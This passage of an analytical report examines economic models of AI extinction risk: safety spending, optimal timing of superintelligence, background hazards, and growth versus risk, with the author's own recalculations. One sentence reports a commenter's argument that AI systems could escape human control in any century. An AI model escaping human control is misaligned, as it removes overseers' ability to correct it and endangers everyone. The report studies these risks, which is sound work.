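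The model has one representative person and a first period of ten years, which ends with a one-time extinction risk. Spending during the period lowers the probability of extinction, δ. If the person survives, the rest of life is worth V, the continuation value. Jones takes V directly from the value of a statistical life instead of building it up from yearly utilities, as he did in his earlier models. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, V is about 180 years of consumption. But a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the risk arrives, so Jones scales the $10 million down to $7.5 million. Discounting at about 1% a year then brings V to roughly 120 years of consumption.

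In Jones's second model, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption per person now alive at r = 2%, and 6,952 years at r = 0.1%. Counting only existing lives, at 180 years of consumption each, gives the future about the same value as an infinite horizon does at r = 3.5% (own calculation).

The person should raise spending until

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income spent on safety and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is measured here against what the person still consumes after paying for safety. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

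His full calibration starts from a 1% risk and assumes that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best share to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is worth $5 million, and rises to 20.2% if a life is worth $15 million. If the danger is 20 years away, the best share is 10.2%, partly because the 40-year-old then has only 20 years to lose. By the same scaling, a danger 40 years away would justify no spending.

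Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best spending share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, because the risk was small, spending did little to reduce it, or both.

Jones then adds the term for future people, which is zero in these results. Each future person is worth twice a living person's V because they have a whole life ahead of them. Counting as many future people as there are people alive today raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

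The model, at least in its March 2025 version, appears to make a mistake when it converts the value of life into yearly spending. It counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year's cost when weighing that spending against the benefit. Paying 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. The benefit is a cut of a third of a percentage point in the risk of losing something worth 120 years of consumption, which is worth 0.4 years. If all ten years of cost are counted, the first dollar spent at the baseline returns 42 cents, and the best level of spending is zero (own calculation). By a rough estimate, the best level would also be zero in more than four fifths of the random runs.

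The approach still supports large spending if the risk is larger. With all ten years charged, Jones's equation gives 8.3% of GDP for an initial risk of 5% and 15.8% for one of 10%, the two medians in Katja Grace's survey. The correction also makes the treatment of future people more important (own calculation, except for Jones's 15.8% and 29.5%):

| Future people counted, as a multiple of today's population | Spending by Jones's method | Spending with all ten years charged |
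|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 49% | 27% |
| 100 | 68% | 49% |

At a 1% risk, some concern for future people decides whether to spend anything at all.

### A basis for government budgets

Longtermists, who think that protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do, have argued that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes because vast numbers of people might otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that governments should reach that conclusion through ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which agencies already use and which is based on what citizens will pay to protect their own lives. The longtermist argument depends on a premise that many citizens reject, and it would justify too much spending. A government that treated the absence of future generations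 as an overwhelming loss would accept extreme costs today for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security, or pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would not keep it in office.

Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the risk at 17% over a century, or 1.85% over the next decade, based mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. At that risk, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

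They propose a package of measures that they project would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the projected cost.

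Excluding everyone not yet born removes only a fifth of the benefit, while discounting over a single decade halves it. The exclusion has a small effect because standard analysis already leaves out most future people. It counts only the lives that a catastrophe in 2035 would end, so the exclusion removes just the people born before then.

Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20. The size of the risk reduction is the weakest part of this calculation, while the value of a life is the best supported. Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 points by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would avert a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a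 thousand of them. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the risk they estimate (own calculation), which is a lot to expect from $400 billion.

The two papers on safety spending differ mostly in their estimates of how much spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion from the United States would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the smaller reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume (own calculation). Shulman and Thornley estimate that the AI part of their package would cost up to $10 billion. At their values, the benefits to Americans alive in 2025 would cover that cost if the spending reduced the risk by about one in 50,000.

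### When AI lengthens the lives being counted

In these spending models, people have about the same number of years to lose whatever happens with AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drops that assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

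Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a probability δ of killing everyone, the launch raises a living person's expected remaining life when (1 − δ) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the cutoff for δ is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The cutoff rises to 98.6% if life afterwards is also twice as good, and falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%, if AI adds only 20 years.

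As in Jones's models with a lower death rate, the cutoff is one minus the ratio of the two effective discount rates, here 0.07% and 2.5%. Bostrom's cutoff is much higher than Jones's 25% or 30% because he assumes mortality falls by a factor of 35 instead of two, and because he gives no weight to people whom a catastrophe would prevent from being born.

A finite horizon or a positive discount rate brings the cutoff down a long way (own calculation, apart from the 97.1%):

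| Pure time preference | Count never stops | Count stops after 1,000 years | Count stops after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 94.4% | 62.0% |
| 1.5% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 51.3% |
| 3% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 41.7% |

Counting only the first century and discounting future years both lower the cutoff because the AI's benefit arrives late. The first century contains 92% of the life-years that people would have without AI but only 7% of those they would have with it. Stopping at a century leaves 97 of the 1,400 years with AI, whereas discounting at 3% leaves the equivalent of 33, so discounting lowers the cutoff more. A discount rate of 1.4% would lower it as much as the century limit does. Once the planner discounts at 3%, adding the century limit lowers the cutoff by less than three points.

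The figure of 1,400 years, which some readers called arbitrary, has little effect on the cutoff at a 3% discount rate. Replacing it with an unlimited life raises the cutoff only from 44.2% to 45.5%, though without discounting, a longer life pushes the cutoff closer to 100%. The years people have left without AI matter more. If ordinary medicine doubled them to 80, the cutoff at 3% would fall to 28%.

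The risk a person would accept also depends on how long they have left to live. At a 3% discount rate, a person with ten years left would accept a 76% risk, and a person with 70 years left would accept 31% (own calculation, with a constant yearly death rate for each). Bostrom likewise concludes, in general terms, that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier.

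Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is full at about seventy and that further years add little, which in effect sets the terminal value of every life to zero at that age. This would make much longer delays worthwhile, because the young would have a normal lifespan to lose and little to gain beyond it. He rejects the idea because he thinks it confuses age with the poor health and loneliness that often accompany it, which a successful AI might remove. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

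### How long to wait

A launch can also be postponed while researchers make the AI safer. In the basic version of Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate m0 before the launch and m1 after it. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p0 and falls at a yearly rate σ. Each year of delay lowers the risk, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. The launch date that maximises expected life-years is

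t* = (1/σ) × ln[p0 × (m0 + σ)/(m0 − m1)],

or today if the formula gives a negative number. The next table shows some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports, with and without a 3% discount rate.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 20% initial risk, no discounting | 20%, discounted | 50%, no discounting | 50%, discounted | 80%, no discounting | 80%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
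| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 14 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. They are shorter when safety improves fast, because the work is soon done, and when it hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. The top row follows from the cutoffs above, since 50% and 80% are both below 97.1% but above the 44.2% that applies at a 3% discount rate.

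Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the centuries of life after a successful launch far more than that of the next few decades. Counting only 100 years also lengthens it, but by less. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the delay rises from 9.4 years to 10.1 with the 100-year count and to 11.3 with a 3% discount rate (own calculation). Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon. If that life is twice as good, the delay with the 3% rate falls from 11.3 years to 6.7.

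These delays depend on a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which overstates near-term deaths. It gives the right average of 40 years left, but most people now alive are young and will not die soon. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, so in the near term delay loses about a third as many lives as the model assumes. At a 0.8% death rate, with safety improving by 10% a year, launching immediately is best only if the initial risk is below about 6%, instead of 18.6%. For an initial risk of 20%, the best delay rises from 8 months to roughly nine to eleven years, if the death rate of people now alive stays between 0.8% and 1% (own calculation). The same correction lowers the discounted cutoff, which at a 3% rate would be 28.5% instead of 44.2% if everyone lived exactly 40 more years.

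Bostrom's later models let the speed of safety research vary. He expects research to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test that system, and to slow after about a year. For many settings, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or a year or two before full deployment.

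The best pause is longer if people would live longer even without superintelligence, because they have more time to wait for a safer system. In one scenario with an 80% initial risk and a 3% discount rate, the best pause is 6.3 years. If mortality before launch falls to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, so that people can expect to live for centuries, the best pause rises to 18 years, and to 34 years if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%.

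### The objections to Bostrom's count

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Drawing on this, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked about a deal that kills 97% of people now and lets the other 3% live 1,400 years. Average remaining life would be 42 years (3% of 1,400), which is more than 40, so the deal passes the test.

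Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the gains are distributed and the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. He adds both later. Diminishing returns change little by themselves. With the degree he takes from health economics, the undiscounted cutoff falls from 97% to 93% (own calculation). They also can't distinguish the deal from the gamble, because each person would face the same odds in both if a lottery picked the survivors. Rejecting the deal requires a principle about the distribution itself, such as a special objection to sacrificing most people for the benefit of a few.

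In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's practical message, which he reads as mostly an argument for accelerating AI. He finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He also has a personal stake, since he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65.

The paper gives some support to his reading. In a version where the planner can also speed up development, with superintelligence ten years away by default and a 20% initial risk, the best launch date is 8.7 years earlier than the default. But Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, because nobody controls the date and attempts to control it have other effects. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving to less careful countries, governments building oppressive systems to enforce the pause, and a temporary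 ban becoming permanent. He gives much less space to the ways haste could go wrong.

The most common complaint on the forum was that the paper leaves out future people. Several readers pointed out that people now alive care whether humanity continues, so counting only their own life-years misses part of what they want. Value of a statistical life figures also miss this, because they measure what people pay to reduce their own risk of death in a world that would continue without them.

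Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view and is therefore worth working out separately. His earlier papers developed the opposite view, and in one from 2003 he argued that even very long delays can be justified if they reduce the risk of extinction. He added that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to foreigners alive today. A critic replied that climate and nuclear waste policies look decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on these than on amenities for people now alive.

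Caring little about future people is different from not caring at all, and the cutoff is sensitive to the difference. Suppose each living person adds something to the count for humanity's survival, measured as in Jones's paper, so that one future generation is worth twice a living person's remaining life without AI. Suppose also that the AI does not change what those later lives are worth. The cutoffs are then as follows (own calculation, except for Bostrom's 97.1%):

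| Future generations counted | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff, 3% on people's own lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 1 | 91.9% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 14.5% | 0.4% |

The numbers in the table depend on the assumption that AI does nothing for later generations. If AI lengthened their lives as much as ours, and they would never have had such lives otherwise, the undiscounted cutoff would stay at 97.1% no matter how many of them the planner counted. The table is appropriate for someone who expects medicine to reach the same point eventually without superintelligence, so that AI mainly benefits people who would have died before then.

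Concern for future people also affects the best launch date. One LessWrong reader modified Bostrom's timing model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations, and found the results very sensitive to the change. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, such people would wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19% (this report's calculation, using the reader's method). Similarly, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021), humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

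How much people now alive would pay for humanity to continue after them is an empirical question, and neither Jones nor Bostrom measures it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists try to persuade other citizens, and that governments then fund projects such as refuges, which mainly benefit later generations, to the extent that present people are willing to pay for them.

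## Letting the risk of later extinction set the horizon

The death rate gives a planner who counts only living people a horizon that fades out gradually. A yearly chance of human extinction does the same for a planner who counts everyone. If civilisation faces a constant background hazard λ, the chance that it still exists t years from now is e^(−λt), and its expected remaining duration is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ.

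If the risk of extinction is a constant 0.1% a year, the expected time until extinction is 1,000 years. The planner doesn't have to choose a final year, because each year is weighted by the probability that anyone will be alive in it.

### A yearly risk instead of a last year

The Stern Review sets its horizon this way, using a pure time preference of 0.1% a year that represents only the chance that the world ends. This rate implies that humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000 (own calculation). Like counting all future years without a cutoff, a constant hazard keeps the planner's decisions from changing merely because time has passed, since people alive in the year 3000 could still expect humanity to last another 1,000 years on average.

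Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use 0.1% as today's hazard, crediting Stern. They separately cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who use the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals to put humanity's natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. If both figures are right, human activity causes nearly all of today's extinction risk.

A model that simply adds the extinction hazard λ to the discount rate treats the hazard as fixed, but technology or policy could change a danger that people cause. Suppose a planner has no pure time preference, the population is stable, γ is 2, ordinary growth is 2% a year and the hazard is 0.1% a year. The planner would launch an AI that brings a singularity if the launch carried an extinction risk of up to 0.7%. If the AI also halved the hazard in every later year, this cutoff would rise to 50%. If it instead raised the annual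 hazard by more than seven in a million, the planner would reject it even if the launch itself carried no risk (own calculation).

If the planner is impatient enough to bring the effective discount rate to 2%, the hazard matters much less. Halving the hazard raises the cutoff only from 7.1% to 9.5%, and the planner would accept an AI that raised the hazard from 0.1% to as much as 0.25%.

### The same danger in every century

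The philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed the basic model of how a constant hazard affects the value of safety work. *High Risk, Low Reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, builds on it, and *Summary* (Harris 2023) explains Thorstad's paper for general readers.

Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same extinction risk λ, now measured per century. If people survive this century, they gain v and then face the same prospects as before. The expected value of the future, W, therefore satisfies

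W = (1 − λ) × (v + W).

Solving this gives W = (1 − λ) × v/λ. The prize for surviving this century, v + W, is v/λ. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × λ, so it is worth

f × λ × v/λ = f × v.

If extinction risk is the same every century, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If each century is worth v and the risk is 20% per century, halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v. At a 2% risk, it adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50v. The gain is v/2 in both cases. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than v.

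Thorstad uses this to challenge the view that preventing extinction outweighs every other priority. An action that removes one trillionth of this century's risk is worth one trillionth of a century of human life. If eight billion people are alive throughout the century, that equals about ten months of one person's life (own calculation). Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

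The result depends on measuring safety work by the share of the risk it removes. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, because the future it protects is ten times longer in the second case. The risk cutoff for AI is also measured in percentage points, since the planner adds a probability δ of extinction to whatever other dangers exist. The planner therefore stakes a future worth v/λ on the AI, and that value depends on the later hazard.

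Letting later centuries be worth more than this one changes the result as well. The next table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in units of v, if the value of a century stays constant or grows with its number in the sequence, that number squared, or that number cubed (own calculation):

| Value of later centuries | 20% risk per century | 2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
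| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 |

The 0.5 and 4.5 match the range that Harris reports from Thorstad's paper. Safety work is worth more in the lower-risk column because a long future gives growth time to accumulate. Thorstad concludes that the case for reducing extinction risk is strongest when the risk is low, although many people who want to prioritize this work do so because they think the risk is high.

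Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model by replacing centuries with years and letting the effects of an action last for any period. It considers four of the growth patterns in the table and an S-shaped path that levels off. It also examines when the sum stays finite, because a planner learns nothing from comparing infinite totals. All five patterns give a finite total if the yearly risk settles at any constant level above zero, since the chance of survival eventually shrinks faster than any power of time grows (own calculation). Unlimited exponential growth gives an infinite total if it is faster than the hazard, as in the models where utility has no ceiling. Muñoz Morán thinks a cap on value is reasonable, however high, because the universe is expanding and people can reach only a limited amount of matter.

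### A time of perils

Many people who worry about extinction expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this. If the risk is λ1 in this century and λ in each later one, the prize for surviving this century is still v/λ. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

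f × v × λ1/λ.

With a 20% risk this century and 0.01% in each later one, the ratio is 2,000, so the same action is worth 2,000 times as much as under a constant risk. The next table shows how the assumed later risk determines the result when the current risk is 20% (own calculation):

| Risk in each later century | Prize for surviving this century, in centuries | Value of halving this century's risk, in centuries |
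|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The fall in risk also has to come soon. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries before dropping to 0.01%, the multiplier falls from 2,000 to 1,600. It falls to 269 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to about 1 if it lasts fifty (own calculation). After fifty such centuries, humanity has almost no chance of reaching the safe period, so that period adds almost nothing to the value of acting now. According to Harris, Thorstad thinks the argument for overwhelming importance works only if the dangerous period lasts less than 50 centuries, the later risk is below 1% per century, and centuries become more valuable over time.

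In Muñoz Morán's example, extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for the first hundred years, which gives an 80% chance of surviving the century, and 0.01% a year afterwards. The universe lasts 10,000 years, and an action halves the risk for the first five years. If every year is worth the same, the action adds about 29 years of value. If the risk never fell, the action would add 2.5 years. If the risk fell but the universe never ended, it would add 45 (own calculation). The assumed drop in risk therefore affects the result far more here than the end of the universe does.

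Any pure time preference weakens the effect of the later hazard. The table gives the value of the future, in years of constant welfare, for a planner who has reached the end of this century (own calculation):

| Discount rate apart from the hazard | Later risk of 20% per century | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 448 | 9,950 | About 1,000,000 |
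| 0.1% a year | 309 | 909 | 999 |
| 1% a year | 82 | 99 | 100 |
| 2% a year | 45 | 50 | 50 |

For a planner who does not discount, the value of the future changes by a factor of more than 2,000 depending on whether later centuries will be safe, but a planner who discounts at 2% can ignore the question.

### Should the planner expect later centuries to be safe?

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a large fall in risk and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, perhaps because countries learn to coordinate or governments become more patient. He replies that some countries already contain 15% of the world's population, so coordinating everyone is unlikely to reduce the risk enough. He also doubts that any government will be much more patient than its average voter.

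Another reason is that people might settle other planets. This would help against some disasters, but Thorstad thinks it would offer little protection against bioterrorism or misaligned AI, which he considers more worrying.

Thorstad takes most seriously an economic argument from an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. In that version, societies accept more danger while they are poor and spend more on safety once they are rich, so the risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad objects that the model ties the danger to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology. He adds that extra spending may not be enough. Protecting the Earth from asteroids, for example, would require deflection technology, which mining companies or armies might use in ways that make an impact more likely. Governments may also fail to reach the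 level of spending that is optimal in the model.

Readers of Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Thorstad leaves out artificial intelligence, which one of them called the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. The argument is that an AI with the right goals could guard against every other danger. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote, saying its premises are too complex for one paper. Another reader replied that such an AI would have to be nearly perfect to matter much. If it permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v, a large gain but far from an astronomical one.

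Wei Dai, also commenting there, argued that the risk should fall once humanity reaches technological maturity, when few new inventions remain. A civilisation could then build defences against every known danger without worrying about new ones. The risk could stay at 10% per century only if some danger had no affordable defence, and he put the chance of that at perhaps 20%. A software engineer in the same discussion disagreed, arguing that AI systems could escape human control in any century as long as they were much more capable than people.

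A planner can see how much this argument matters without settling it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the later risk is 0.01% per century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected prize for surviving this century is then 105v, compared with 5v if the risk were certain to stay high. The prize would fall to 10v only if the planner thought the safe future was about 0.05% likely (own calculation). The planner has to average the values of the possible futures. Averaging the hazards first and then dividing v by the result would give only 5.05v.

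To justify the constant-hazard result, the planner must therefore either be almost certain that the time of perils hypothesis is false or refuse to let an improbable but enormous future determine the decision. Many people do refuse, for the same reason they would turn down repeated bets that accept a high risk of extinction in exchange for a larger expected total.

### Why richer societies might become safer

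Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model meets one of Thorstad's objections, because technology raises the hazard directly. The December 2024 version of their *Existential Risk and Growth* sets out the model in full. Let A be the level of technology, which grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying to detect pandemics early. Consumption is then C = A × x, and the yearly hazard is

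λ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant and β is larger than both 1 and α. With x fixed, better technology makes the world more dangerous. The assumption that β exceeds α means that people could lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If that were impossible, only a collapse in consumption could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

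While people are poor, the planner sets x at 1 and accepts the growing danger. Later the planner starts to hold consumption back, and from then on balances the two sides of

C^(1−γ) = β × λ × V,

where V is the continuation value. The left side is the utility from a small proportional increase in consumption. The right side is the expected loss from the extra danger that comes with it.

If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption halves the left side, so the right side has to halve too. The continuation value rises towards a ceiling as people get richer, so the hazard has to fall, and it keeps falling for as long as consumption grows. Rich people gain little from extra consumption and have a lot to lose, so they buy more safety.

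Humanity's chance of never suffering such a catastrophe depends on the total area under the hazard curve, which adds up the hazard over all future years. If the area is finite, the chance is above zero. Any hazard that stays constant has an infinite area, so it makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the outcome depends on γ:

| Curvature γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of long-run survival |
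|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

The condition for survival, γ above 1, also puts a ceiling on flow utility in Jones's models. The result holds at any positive discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care about the distant future.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, the discount rate and technology growth are both 2%, and the hazard is 0.1% today. The hazard rises to nearly 0.18% over about 25 years and eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years (own calculation, from their formulas). The chance of surviving forever, ignoring natural disasters, is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would spend less time in the dangerous period.

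Stopping all technological progress would freeze the hazard at a positive level and make catastrophe certain. Very slow progress would also make it certain. With the simulation's parameters, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time to leave any chance of long-run survival (own calculation). Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare stagnation to repeatedly returning the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century each time.

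The December 2025 version keeps the central claim, and its abstract says that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post from a business newsletter, quotes the paper's qualification that if the danger comes from experiments with new technology, bringing them forward doesn't change the total risk, and raises it if running them faster makes each one more dangerous. The newsletter nevertheless concludes that civilisation can reduce the danger only by moving forward.

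That conclusion goes beyond what the model supports. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is the reason the hazard falls. The result also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety improves at its own pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and faster progress reduces the chance of survival from positive to zero.

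A faster race to build AI could resemble that example. The model also relies on a single planner choosing the best policy, so it addresses only part of Thorstad's criticism. Two rivals like those in Tan's race would each ignore a danger that neither could reduce by holding back, even if they became richer.

### When survival is possible, the sum no longer ends

The risk of later extinction can replace a fixed time horizon only if it remains large enough. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the chance of survival levels off at 65%, so years in the distant future count for almost two thirds as much as they would if survival were certain. Without discounting, the expected length of the future is infinite, and the planner again needs some other way to make the total expected value finite.

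The expected number of remaining years can be infinite even when catastrophe is certain. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually equals a constant divided by the number of years that have passed. In their formula, that constant is the discount rate divided by (β − α) times the growth rate. If it is 1 or less, the chance of survival falls to zero so slowly that the expected number of remaining years is infinite (own calculation). This happens with the discount and growth rates in the simulation, so an undiscounted sum has no finite value there even though humanity is sure to die out.

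Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid the problem by discounting, and they allow the discount rate to include any natural danger that nobody can prevent. For a planner with no pure time preference, the rate would consist only of this natural danger. If that danger is one in 870,000 a year and there is a 65% chance of getting past the human-made dangers, the expected length of the future is about 566,000 years. If today's 0.1% annual hazard instead lasted forever, it would be 1,000 years.

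This difference also affects decisions about AI. In Jones's singularity case with γ at 2, the undiscounted cutoff is 0.7% if the hazard stays at 0.1%, and about 0.001% if the hazard follows the simulated path and only natural danger remains in the end (own calculation, assuming AI doesn't change those hazards). So two planners who agree about today's danger, the discount rate and the benefits of AI can tolerate risks that differ by a factor of several hundred because they expect different dangers in later centuries.

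### Physical limits and very long delays

If humanity has some chance of surviving the technologies it invents, the physical universe sets the final horizon. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could support at least 10^23 people at a time. On that estimate, each second of delay in settling them loses the potential for about 10^14 human lives.

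Bostrom argued that the value of the long-term future favours safety over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny share of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. With a future of one billion years at a constant yearly value, 10 million years is 1% of the total.

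The estimate assumes that people are safe while they wait. In Gan's model of AI development, by contrast, systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause. The next table shows the longest delay worth accepting to cut a one-time risk from 1% to zero, if life after the delay is so much better that the waiting years hardly count (own calculation):

| Assumption | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
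| No danger while waiting, and a future of a billion years | 10 million years |
| Natural danger only, at one in 870,000 a year | 8,700 years |
| A hazard of 0.1% a year while waiting | 10 years |
| An effective discount rate of 2% a year | 6 months |

In the third row, the length of the future after the delay makes no difference. Each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of losing that entire future, so ten years of waiting cancel the one-point gain in safety. A planner who expects a time of perils followed by billions of safe years therefore has a strong reason to reduce the risk of each dangerous step, but should accept only a limited delay to do so. A longer delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one point, as in Bostrom's later timing model, where safety research continues during the pause.

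The 10-million-year figure also depends on those billions of years being fairly safe. Thorstad's doubts apply here too, because a civilisation that faced a constant 20% risk per century would last about 450 years on average, however long it could physically survive.

### Progress that brings the end closer

*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Toby Ord, 2024) examines the opposite policy, speeding everything up. The usual argument for it is that if every later improvement arrives a year sooner, people are better off in each following year. Ord showed that the total effect depends on whether the end of humanity also arrives a year sooner.

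Advancing progress by a year amounts to skipping the present year and starting from next year's conditions. If something outside human control fixes the end date, humanity loses one year at today's standard and gains one at the standard it would have reached by then. In Jones's calibration with γ at 2, the lost year is worth 6 units and the gained year nearly 7, so the net benefit without discounting is about one unit. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses the 6 units and gains nothing.

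At those values, speeding up is harmful if it has more than a one-in-seven chance of also bringing the end forward by a year. If utility had no ceiling and the final year were worth 60 units, the chance would have to exceed nine in ten (own calculation). A planner who discounts at 2% would give almost no weight to losing a year 1,000 years from now, but would count a benefit of about half a unit from reaching higher living standards sooner.

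The two possibilities correspond to different sources of danger. Faster invention does not make an asteroid arrive sooner, but developing a dangerous technology sooner does bring forward the catastrophe it triggers. Jones's AI models have this second form, because the total risk depends on how far the planner goes and not on the speed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time people spend with dangerous technology, a benefit that moving the end date alone leaves out.

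Ord concluded that nobody knows enough about these connections to be confident that general progress is good in the long run. He suggested advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly write that supporting vaccines and discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

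## What the years after survival or catastrophe are worth

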